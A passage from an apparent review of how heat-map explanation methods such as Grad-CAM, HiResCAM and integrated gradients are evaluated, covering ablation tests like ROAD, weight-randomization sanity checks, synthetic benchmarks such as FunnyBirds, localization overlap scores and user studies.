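| 10% | 74.9% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 14.7% | 67.5% | 45.6% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 10.9% | 60.4% | 24.6% |

When the removed pixels were filled with a constant value and the network was retrained, removing half the picture lowered accuracy no more than removing a tenth, as we would expect if the network was using the shape of the removed area to classify the picture. When the pixels were filled in from their neighbours, retraining made little difference to accuracy with 10% of the picture removed but a large difference with 90% removed, so heavily altered pictures were still unlike those the network was first trained on.

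The eight methods nevertheless ranked similarly with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and named the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). It took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Without retraining, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with ROAD. On Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs, the correlation was slightly lower with ROAD than with a constant fill.

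All eight methods were variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Domeniconi and colleagues applied ROAD to class activation maps, using the average difference between the two orders:

ROAD = average of (class probability after removing the least relevant pixels − class probability after removing the most relevant)

In a test of ROAD, researchers removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On four networks, methods such as Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM scored well above three trivial maps, one random and two nearly constant. Separating real methods from trivial maps is a useful check, which Average Drop fails, but passing it is only weak evidence that a metric can rank serious methods. ROAD is also the ablation part of ARCC, the score the same researchers used to test RefineCAM.

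ROAD still favours smooth maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. The way ROAD fills in removed pixels may contribute. It estimates them from their neighbours, which restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly but fails in the middle of a large hole. Removing the pixels chosen by a scattered map therefore erases very little information, while a class activation map erases whole regions.

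### Making small deletions familiar

ROAR trains a new network for each heat map method and each share of pixels. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapt the network once and test every method on it:

1. Continue training the network on ImageNet, with one random patch blacked out in half of the pictures.
2. Divide each test picture into 16 patches.
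3. Black out one patch at a time and record the drop in the class score.
4. Add up the heat map's values within each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the drops and these sums.

The deleted patch is random, so its position gives no information about the class. The choice of fill has little effect on how the methods rank. Rankings with black patches had a correlation of 0.99 with those for random noise and 0.96 with those for blur.

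Hesse and colleagues measured how much the adapted network differs from the original. ResNet-50's accuracy on full pictures rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its accuracy with the most damaging patch removed from each picture rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. The probability for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

They ranked 23 methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM. In ordinary ablation tests on ResNet-50, the class activation maps scored higher than the other methods. After the extra training, a version of integrated gradients that starts from random noise scored highest, with a correlation of 0.25. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM were still the best of the class activation maps, and averaging over noisy copies made Grad-CAM++ worse. The ranking changed only moderately, with a correlation of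 0.89 between single-patch tests before and after the extra training. On networks where explanations generally scored higher, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM tended to do best.

The winning score of 0.25 is low for this test. BagNet-33, a network designed to add up evidence from small patches, reached 0.80 with its built-in explanation. However, like occlusion, the test does not detect redundant features in separate patches. It also cannot measure detail within a patch, and the coarse class activation maps did slightly better when the patches were larger.

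Training a classifier on images with larger deletions may allow tests that delete more of each image. After Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet on images with half of the patches removed at random, removing patches changed its predictions much less often. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also relies on fine-tuning, and reports better assessments of explanations than earlier tests across several types of data. The paper's planned future work includes other ways of altering the input, such as blur, and fine-tuning with limited training data.

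### Fills from generative models

Another approach is to fill in the removed pixels with plausible content from a generative model. Rong and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a GAN, a network trained to produce realistic images. With 10% of the pixels replaced, the classifier's accuracy was 74.5% without retraining and 74.8% with it, so the filled-in images were apparently similar to those it was trained on. With 90% replaced, the figures were 25.5% and 59.4%. The GAN also added details that weren't in the original images, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and it needed substantial training of its own.

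Better image generators would reduce the visible errors, but Picard and colleagues' more basic objection is that a generator can restore the evidence the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow and the test removes it, but the generator uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow, so the faithful map gets a bad score. If a map wrongly marks the dog instead, the generator may replace the dog with snow and add to the evidence. In another example, a diffusion model restored nearly the same picture after two very different removals, one of them random, so the maps behind them would get similar deletion scores.

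Simple fills based on neighbouring pixels can have a milder form of this problem. A generated background is a reasonable replacement when the classifier relies on the object, but researchers usually run these tests because they do not know what the classifier relies on.

Picard and colleagues therefore propose a fill that depends on the network but not on the photograph. They search for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero. In a ResNet-50, those inputs are the averages of the 2,048 final feature maps, so the maps would all be blank and the class scores would come only from the constants in the last layer. The resulting images look very different from one network to another. In their measurements, this fill balanced removing information against staying close to the training data better than the standard fills did.

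Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible image. An image that is neutral as a whole may also stop being neutral when a test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, because the pieces have new edges and surroundings. A better compromise on those two measures doesn't show that the fill ranks heat maps correctly. Showing that would require cases where the right answer is known.

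## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers can create cases with a known right answer in two ways. They change the network so drastically that a faithful heat map would have to change too, or they build the images, and sometimes part of the network, so that they know in advance which regions can affect the class score.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A heat map that explains what a network learned in training should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a widely used test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed heat maps for Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, then randomized the layer that produces the class scores and computed the maps again. They continued down the network one block at a time until every weight was random, after 17 steps.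 In another version, they randomized a single layer and left the others unchanged.

They compared the new maps with the originals using four measures:

- the rank correlation between the pixels' values
- the same correlation with the signs removed
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- a correlation based on the directions of the edges in the two maps

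Removing the signs of pixel values can hide a complete reversal. Suppose three pixels have values of 3, −2 and 1 before randomization and −3, 2 and −1 after it. The ordinary rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, but without the signs it is 1. Integrated gradients behaved somewhat similarly. The ordinary correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the outline of a bird remained visible for several more steps.

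Grad-CAM's maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, so it passed the test. Guided Grad-CAM failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, whose pictures also hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues compare such pictures to the output of an edge detector, which needs no classifier. Someone using Guided Grad-CAM to look for a fault in a network could therefore get much the same picture from a network that had learned nothing.

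Grad-CAM passes less clearly when the maps are compared by SSIM, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that randomizing the last layer changes the channel weights but not the feature maps. Suppose two feature maps have values of 4 and 3 on a bird, and 0.4 and 0.3 on the background. Whatever the random weights are, the bird's total is ten times the background's. All weights that make the totals positive therefore give the same rescaled map, with 1 on the bird and 0.1 on the background. If the totals are negative, ReLU makes the map blank. Real feature maps are not exactly proportional, but a strongly active object can easily stay bright.

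Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of small pictures of digits and clothes, and trained networks until they gave the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training pictures. Such a network can only memorize, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but still covered most of the digit, so a person could have mistaken them for a sensible explanation.

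### Objections to the randomization test

A sound method can give similar maps for a trained network and a random one. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map for the trained network highlights it, and a map for a random network may well do the same. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) changed the task so that the two maps should differ. They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half ones. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, so a failure can come from the choice of pictures. However, the evidence consists of example maps for only plain gradients and guided backpropagation, so it doesn't directly overturn the result for Guided Grad-CAM.

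The way the random weights are drawn may also affect the results. Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two ways of drawing them, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results depend on the randomization technique.

A method can also do well for a bad reason, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. For matching patches of two maps, A and B, the part of SSIM that compares their patterns is:

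(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.04 and a C of 0.0009, the result is about 0.01, which counts as an almost complete change. A method that produces random maps would therefore do extremely well on this test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of the success of gradient maps may be unrelated to faithfulness.

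Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass behind a dog, no higher layer can, whether its weights are trained or random, so the grass should stay dark in the map. Strong features also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron with random weights has two equal-sized groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their formula, when the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. Randomizing one layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores clearly correlated with the original ones.

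Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did worse than gradients, gradient times value and integrated gradients when the weights were randomized, but better than all three in an occlusion test that replaced patches with blurred copies. Grad-CAM was not part of this comparison. Noise and features that survive randomization could explain the contradiction. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that pass.

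Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of a picture before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noise. Another version randomizes the whole network and doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy of the result, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly:

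score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

For example, a rise from 2 to 3 gives a score of 0.5. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should be more disordered.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. The entropy version of the test ranked the methods very differently from the original and put guided backpropagation above plain gradients. Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a random map in some settings. Its ReLU may lower its ranking, because setting much of a map to zero puts those values in one bin and reduces the entropy. Every method's maps changed at least a little, so all ten methods, including guided backpropagation, passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

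A map can depend on the model's weights and still be wrong. In the earlier example with two equally bright corners, Grad-CAM would respond to new weights in the head, yet it gives half the credit to a corner that the head ignores. A model can also be trained so that its heat maps change while its accuracy stays the same. Some researchers still conclude too much when a method passes the random-weights test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed when the weights were random, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

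### Grids of photographs

To find out whether a map highlights the right place, researchers need pictures in which they know what the right place is. The grid pointing game uses four photographs of different classes, arranged in a 2 × 2 grid. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive values that lie in that class's cell:

score = positive values in the cell / positive values in the whole grid

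If a map for "tabby cat" totals 6 in the cat's cell and 1, 2 and 1 in the others, it scores 0.6. A uniform map scores 0.25. The sofa behind the cat counts as correct, so the test doesn't penalize a map for showing that the network used the cat's surroundings.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) points out a weakness in this test. The network processes the whole grid, so a dog in the bottom right corner can raise the score for a different breed in the top left, because the two share features such as fur and ears. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore correctly show what affected the score.

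Their solution, called DiFull, cuts the connections between the cells. It works as follows:

1. Run each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately.
2. Put the resulting feature maps together in a grid.
3. Give each cell its own head, which pools only the values from that cell.
4. Compute a heat map for the class score from one of these heads.

Nothing outside the chosen cell can affect the score, so any highlighting there is an error. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. A method that highlights everything resembling the class will highlight both cells. A less strict version, DiPart, also has separate heads but lets receptive fields cross the borders between cells, and its results were similar.

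The experiments used VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. At the last layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did worse on DiFull than in the ordinary grid game, because they highlighted both copies of the repeated class. The same averaging fault appeared in the VGG-16 with a blind zone. LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, didn't have this problem.

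Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull doesn't show that its usual maps for ResNet-18 contain the same error. A standard ResNet's head pools over the whole grid, so at the last layer Grad-CAM gives the exact contribution of every cell. DiFull replaces that head with one that pools only part of the grid, which makes the error possible.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues found that published rankings can also mislead because they compare methods applied at different layers. Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer but integrated gradients at the pixels, so Grad-CAM is used to explain only the layers after it, while integrated gradients is used to explain the entire network. Grad-CAM also benefits because the feature maps at the last convolutional layer locate objects fairly well before any method weights them.

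Grad-CAM did far better in the grid game than the gradient methods when each was used at its usual layer. The gradient methods' positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. When Rao and colleagues computed all the maps at the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times value did about as well as Grad-CAM. This is unsurprising for gradient times value on ResNet-18, where it amounts to HiResCAM at the last layer. Grad-CAM located the right cell very poorly at early layers.

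*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), by the same researchers, extended the comparison to seven networks. Integrated gradients and gradient times value improved steadily when applied closer to the last layer, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM did poorly except near the end of the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored well at every depth, although its results varied a lot with the rules used to pass values back through the network.

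Blurring narrowed the gap even when the methods were applied at different layers. On VGG-11, heavily blurred integrated gradients maps computed at the pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM maps computed at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning that they more often succeeded and failed on the same images. This suggests that much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from its smoothness. On ResNet-18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient times value. Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalization, a step that recentres values inside the network and can flip the signs of individual contributions. When they added batch normalization to a VGG-11, blurring stopped helping there too.

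However, smooth maps can score well on the grid test because each cell is 224 pixels wide, and a blurred map loses points only where it spills over a border. The score is also the same whether the heat inside the right cell is on the cat's face or on a blank wall, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, LayerCAM could count evidence against the cat as evidence for it and still get a perfect score, as long as the error stayed within the cell.

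### FunnyBirds: removing one part at a time

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests at a finer scale, using 3D graphics of 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied lighting, viewpoints and background objects. Because software draws every image, it can redraw the same bird without its beak, leaving no black patch or blurred hole where the beak was.

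A network trained only on complete birds would never have processed a bird without a beak, so Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from half of the training images. If the remaining parts matched several species, they counted all of those species as correct.

Attribution methods give values to pixels, so the researchers add up the values within each part to get the part's importance. They then compute three scores from 0 to 1:

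- **Completeness** measures whether the map marks the parts that matter. The marked parts should be enough to identify the species, keeping only those parts should preserve the network's answer, and removing them should change it. The score also falls if the map marks parts or background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.
- **Correctness** compares the importance of the five parts with the drop in the class score when each one is missing. It is the rank correlation, rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship.
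- **Contrastivity** checks whether the map depends on the class. Suppose a bird shares its beak and feet with species A, and its wings and tail with species B. The beak and feet should get more heat in the map for A than in the map for B, and the wings and tail should get less.

Suppose that removing the beak lowers the class score most, followed by the wings, tail, feet and eyes. If a map swaps the beak and wings but ranks the other parts correctly, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the correctness score is 0.95. A map that is identical for every class, like Eigen-CAM's, would get 0 for contrastivity because neither species would have more heat on its own parts.

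Grad-CAM was the only class activation map in the comparison. The table gives its three scores and their mean, the overall score. The last column gives the overall score for integrated gradients.

| Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall | Integrated gradients, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
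| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Grad-CAM had the highest overall score of the six methods on VGG-16, but its lead of 0.01 is too small to mean much, because when Hesse and colleagues trained networks a second time, the overall scores of the two methods they checked changed by up to 0.039. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM came third of six, well behind integrated gradients. On the vision transformer, it came fifth of eight, and its contrastivity was about what random guessing would give.

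Grad-CAM's correctness score of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.1, even though the method divides the class score exactly among the cells of this network's last layer. Those cells are large compared with a beak or an eye. If one bright cell covers the eyes, the beak and part of a wing, the enlarged map can't show which of them mattered. Hesse and colleagues suggest that poor localization and small parts may explain why coarse methods miss relevant parts. But coarseness can't be the only reason for the low scores, because every method they tried on both networks did worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16.

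All the methods were weak on correctness, with no score above 0.79. This may be partly due to the reference, which is made by removing one part at a time and, like occlusion, misses redundant evidence. Redundancy is likely in this dataset, because only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" relies on the simplifying assumption that the network handles each part separately.

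Completeness has a similar gap. If either of two different sets of parts is enough to identify the species, a map gets a perfect score on the first check for marking either set, even if the network doesn't use that set. The checks that remove parts can catch some of these errors because they measure the network's output.

### Planted shortcuts

The hospital markers on chest X-rays were an accidental shortcut, but researchers can also plant one on purpose. They could stamp a watermark on every training photograph of a horse and on no others, or paste cut-out animals onto new backgrounds so that every dog is on a beach and every cat is in a kitchen. If the network uses the watermark or the background, a faithful map should highlight it.

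Researchers need to test separately whether the network relies on the watermark, because it might have learned to recognise horses without it. Suppose that stamping the watermark on photographs of cows raises the average probability of "horse" from 1% to 90%. The network clearly relies on the watermark, so a map for "horse" that leaves it dark is wrong. If the probability rises only to 2%, a map that leaves it dark may be correct. The COVID-19 study tested for the same kind of reliance by swapping the markers between X-rays.

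Yona and Greenfeld reduced this uncertainty by making one of the two clues useless. They randomly added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, so neither could have looked only at the wrong object. The same picture therefore has a different correct map for each network. In the published examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other.

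They also made pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One photograph determined the label and came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso. The other was chosen at random from five different classes, so it contained no information about the label. Before training on these pairs, a ResNet-18's maps covered both the espresso and the baboon. After training, they covered only the espresso. The network was only about 77% accurate, so it is less certain here that the network always used the right photograph.

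Neither experiment included a class activation map, but the way these maps work suggests which shortcuts they would have trouble revealing. On ResNet-50, even a tiny watermark would appear as a large, soft blob. The blob would still point to a watermark in an empty corner, but if the watermark was on the horse's flank, the map would look as if the classifier had used the horse itself, because a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. A shortcut that affects the whole picture, such as a slight blue tint, has no specific location to highlight.

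### From artificial images to ordinary photographs

A failure on artificial images is easier to generalize than a success. DiFull shows that Grad-CAM's formula can credit a region that has no influence, and the reason applies to any network whose head treats positions differently, regardless of the images. A good score comes with no such explanation. Grad-CAM's FunnyBirds rank changed between networks even though the birds stayed the same, so there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold for photographs.

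The largest difference between these synthetic images and ordinary photographs is probably the background. In the FunnyBirds experiments, removing a background object almost never affected the standard networks' class scores. Hesse and colleagues also tried real photographs as backgrounds and textured bird parts, but these hardly affected their results because the networks learned to ignore them. Domeniconi and colleagues placed geometric shapes on backgrounds that were also unrelated to the class. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs often use the surroundings, as the earlier test with VGG-16 and boxes around objects suggested. A method that works well when all the evidence is on one object may therefore do worse when the evidence is spread across a scene, such as a kitchen.

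The grids also leave out difficult photographs. Rao and colleagues used only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, to make sure that each cell contained strong evidence for its own class. The grid scores therefore don't measure how well a method explains uncertain or wrong predictions, which are often the ones people want explained.

Results on synthetic images and photographs partly agree. In the single-patch test on ImageNet photographs, a version of integrated gradients also beat Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. But both tests come from the same research group and measure importance by removing one thing at a time, so both could miss redundant evidence. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

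## Comparisons with human annotations and studies of users

People can easily mark where the object is in an ordinary photograph, but nobody can mark in advance which regions a classifier will use. Comparing a heat map with a person's mark of the object tests localization. User studies test whether people understand a classifier better, or make better decisions, when they see its heat maps.

### Points, boxes and overlap

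A method's score in the pointing game is the share of images in which the hottest point of its heat map lies inside the marked region, so the rest of the map does not affect the score.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions. It divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover, so it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a marked box is 100 by 100 pixels, and a second box of the same size is shifted 30 pixels to the right. They share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000, so the IoU is 0.54. With a shift of 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.43.

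To compare a heat map with a box drawn by an annotator, software keeps the pixels above a threshold, finds the largest connected patch and draws the tightest box around it. This box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the annotator's box is at least 0.5. For ImageNet's localization error, the classifier must also name the right class.

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues reported a top-1 localization error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, compared with 57.20% for CAM on a version of VGG-16 modified for CAM. Grad-CAM had a small lead because the unmodified network classified more photographs correctly. Among the photographs that each network classified correctly, the box was right 62.5% of the time for Grad-CAM and 64.3% for CAM.

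The 0.5 cut-off also hides how well the boxes fit. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that boxes with an IoU of 0.499 and 0.01 both count as failures. On a dataset of bird photographs, an IoU of only 73.12% corresponded to a box accuracy of 98.45%, which makes the task look nearly solved.

### The threshold problem

Many researchers use class activation maps for weakly supervised localization, which means finding objects with a network trained only on class labels. A classifier may need only a duck's head to recognise a duck, so after CAM researchers developed several methods to spread the map over the whole body, for example by hiding parts of the training photographs. Between 2016 and 2019, the best published localization accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on the bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

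Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that most of this progress disappeared in a fair comparison. One reason was the threshold used to draw a box from a map. Suppose one method gives a duck's head 1, its body 0.3 and the water 0.1, while another gives them 1, 0.15 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the first method's box contains the whole duck and the second's only the head. But both maps rank the regions in the same order, and lowering the second method's threshold to 0.12 would give the same box.

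Papers used different thresholds. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) lists 0.2 for CAM and 0.15 for CutMix, a later method, and reports that the value could not be determined from the code for two other methods. Some researchers also chose their settings by checking results on the test photographs.

Choe and colleagues used each method's best threshold and tuned its other settings on the same small set of annotated photographs. The table shows averages over three classifiers. The first two columns give box accuracy, and the third gives a measure based on exact outlines.

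| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of five later methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on the annotated photographs | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
| Blob in the centre of every photograph | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |

No later method beat CAM by more than 0.2 points on average across the three datasets. Placing a blob in the centre of every image, without using the classifier or the image's content, scored only 11 points below CAM on ImageNet, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Training a network on the few annotated photographs worked better than using them to adjust the other methods.

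Choe and colleagues also proved that no threshold can separate the object from the background if part of the background is stronger evidence for the class than part of the object. If water is stronger evidence for "duck" than a duck's feet, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. A box test therefore penalizes a faithful map of a classifier that relies on water.

For this reason, Draelos and Carin argue that IoU should never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. Their results on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 support this. They used networks for which HiResCAM is provably exact and gave each method its best threshold for every class, but on the ResNet, Grad-CAM had a higher mean IoU (31.8%) than HiResCAM (29.1%). Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM tends to spread beyond the regions the network used, which can help it cover the object. They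 add that the IoU of a provably faithful map is still useful for judging the network, because a low value suggests that the network relies on the background.

### Comparisons with doctors' outlines

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. According to a summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM did better than the other six, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. A human benchmark is useful because radiologists don't always agree on exactly where a disease is, so even an excellent map may not match every outline.

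*MedicalPatchNet* also includes a radiologist benchmark in its chest X-ray tests, which use the pointing game under the name "hit rate". Its classifier is built from image patches so that its decisions can be explained without a separate heat map method. Across ten findings, it separated X-rays with a finding from those without about as well as an ordinary network, scoring 0.907 against 0.908 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

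*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on the pointing game, meaning that the hottest point on its map missed the marked area more than half the time.

### The colonoscopy audit

*endoExplain*, a 2026 audit of colonoscopy classifiers, measured both overlap and the effect of ablation on the same images. Its main classifier, an EfficientNet-B0, was trained to recognise polyps. The audit used 1,000 separate images, each with a polyp outlined. For every heat map, the researchers compared the hottest 20% of pixels with the outline, then replaced those pixels with the mean colour and measured the drop in the class score. As a control, they removed a random 20% of each image, repeating this 20 times.

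They adjusted the classifier's probabilities to match its actual accuracy more closely, then reported separate results for the 172 images with an adjusted probability of at least 0.90. A negative drop means the score rose.

| Method | IoU, 172 images | Score drop, 172 images | IoU, all 1,000 | Score drop, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.219 | 0.798 | 0.126 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.169 | 0.672 | 0.130 | −0.370 |
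| XGrad-CAM | 0.202 | 0.518 | 0.134 | −0.600 |
| HiResCAM | 0.350 | 1.657 | 0.219 | 0.321 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.452 | 1.687 | 0.269 | −0.192 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.283 | – | 0.253 | – |
| Random | 0.084 | 1.906 | 0.083 | 0.562 |

On the 172 images, overlap and ablation broadly agree, with Eigen-CAM first and HiResCAM second on both. But random removal lowered the score more than any map did. The 95% confidence interval for random removal, 1.70 to 2.11, overlaps those of Eigen-CAM and HiResCAM, so its lead over these two could be due to chance, but its lead over the other three is too large for that.

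Across all 1,000 images, the two measures ranked the methods differently. Eigen-CAM still had the best overlap, but removing the regions it highlighted raised the score on average. HiResCAM was the only method for which removal lowered the score on average, and it did so by less than random removal.

The training images may explain this. Of the 721 that contained polyps, only 19 showed ordinary polyps, and the rest showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed. In a separate test, the classifier found 98% of the 149 dyed polyps but only two of six ordinary ones, and all 18 of its false alarms were images of dyed tissue left after a polyp's removal. It may therefore have learned to look for dye, but all 1,000 images in the audit showed ordinary, undyed polyps.

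For such a classifier, an ordinary polyp could be weak evidence for the class "polyp", or even evidence against it. If the polyp contributed −0.5 to the score and the rest of the image contributed 2, removing the polyp would raise the score from 1.5 to 2. Eigen-CAM, which does not use the class, could still highlight the polyp as the most conspicuous thing in the image. It would then get a high IoU and a negative drop, and both results would be correct.

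If the random pixels were scattered, random removal may have scored high partly because it left isolated pixels behind, as in pixel-flipping.

On the 172 images, the hottest point lay outside the polyp in 50.6% of Grad-CAM maps but only 5.8% of HiResCAM maps. This difference also needs explaining, because a standard EfficientNet-B0 has a pooled head, so the two methods should give identical maps at its last layer. The audit computed its maps from the "final convolutional block", so it may have used a slightly earlier layer, or the software may have differed.

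The results also varied greatly between networks. The researchers trained three kinds of network three times each and tested all nine on the same 172 images. The share of Grad-CAM maps with their hottest point outside the polyp ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%, and for HiResCAM it ranged from 2.3% to 65.7%. The audit is therefore better evidence that overlap and ablation measures can disagree than that any one method is best.

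### Liking a map and trusting a model

People can prefer a less faithful map. Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers unlabeled Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%, although only HiResCAM was exact for this network.

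Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation, the control. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but many workers were still unsure or wrong.

In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, for photographs that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

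Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better model. But guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, and its pictures hardly change when the network's weights are random. The workers may have trusted the network with the clearer pictures. The study compared only two networks, so it can't show whether clearer pictures usually come from better networks.

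Explanations can also increase trust in wrong answers. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three methods outside the class activation map family with nearly 1,000 people. When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. They also preferred a model with explanations unless one without them was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

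### Deciding whether the classifier is right

In the main task of *HIVE*, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. Participants were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the explanations contained some useful information but not enough to rely on. The 40% figure is not specific to Grad-CAM.

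*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the fine-grained ratings of vague qualities that *HIVE* collects from people are unreliable. This criticism mainly concerns methods that compare an image with training examples, and applies less to the task of choosing between four predictions.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether heat maps improve decisions. They asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a ResNet-34's top prediction for each of 30 photographs. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted class and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. Some photographs had been altered to fool the network.

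| Shown in addition to the confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

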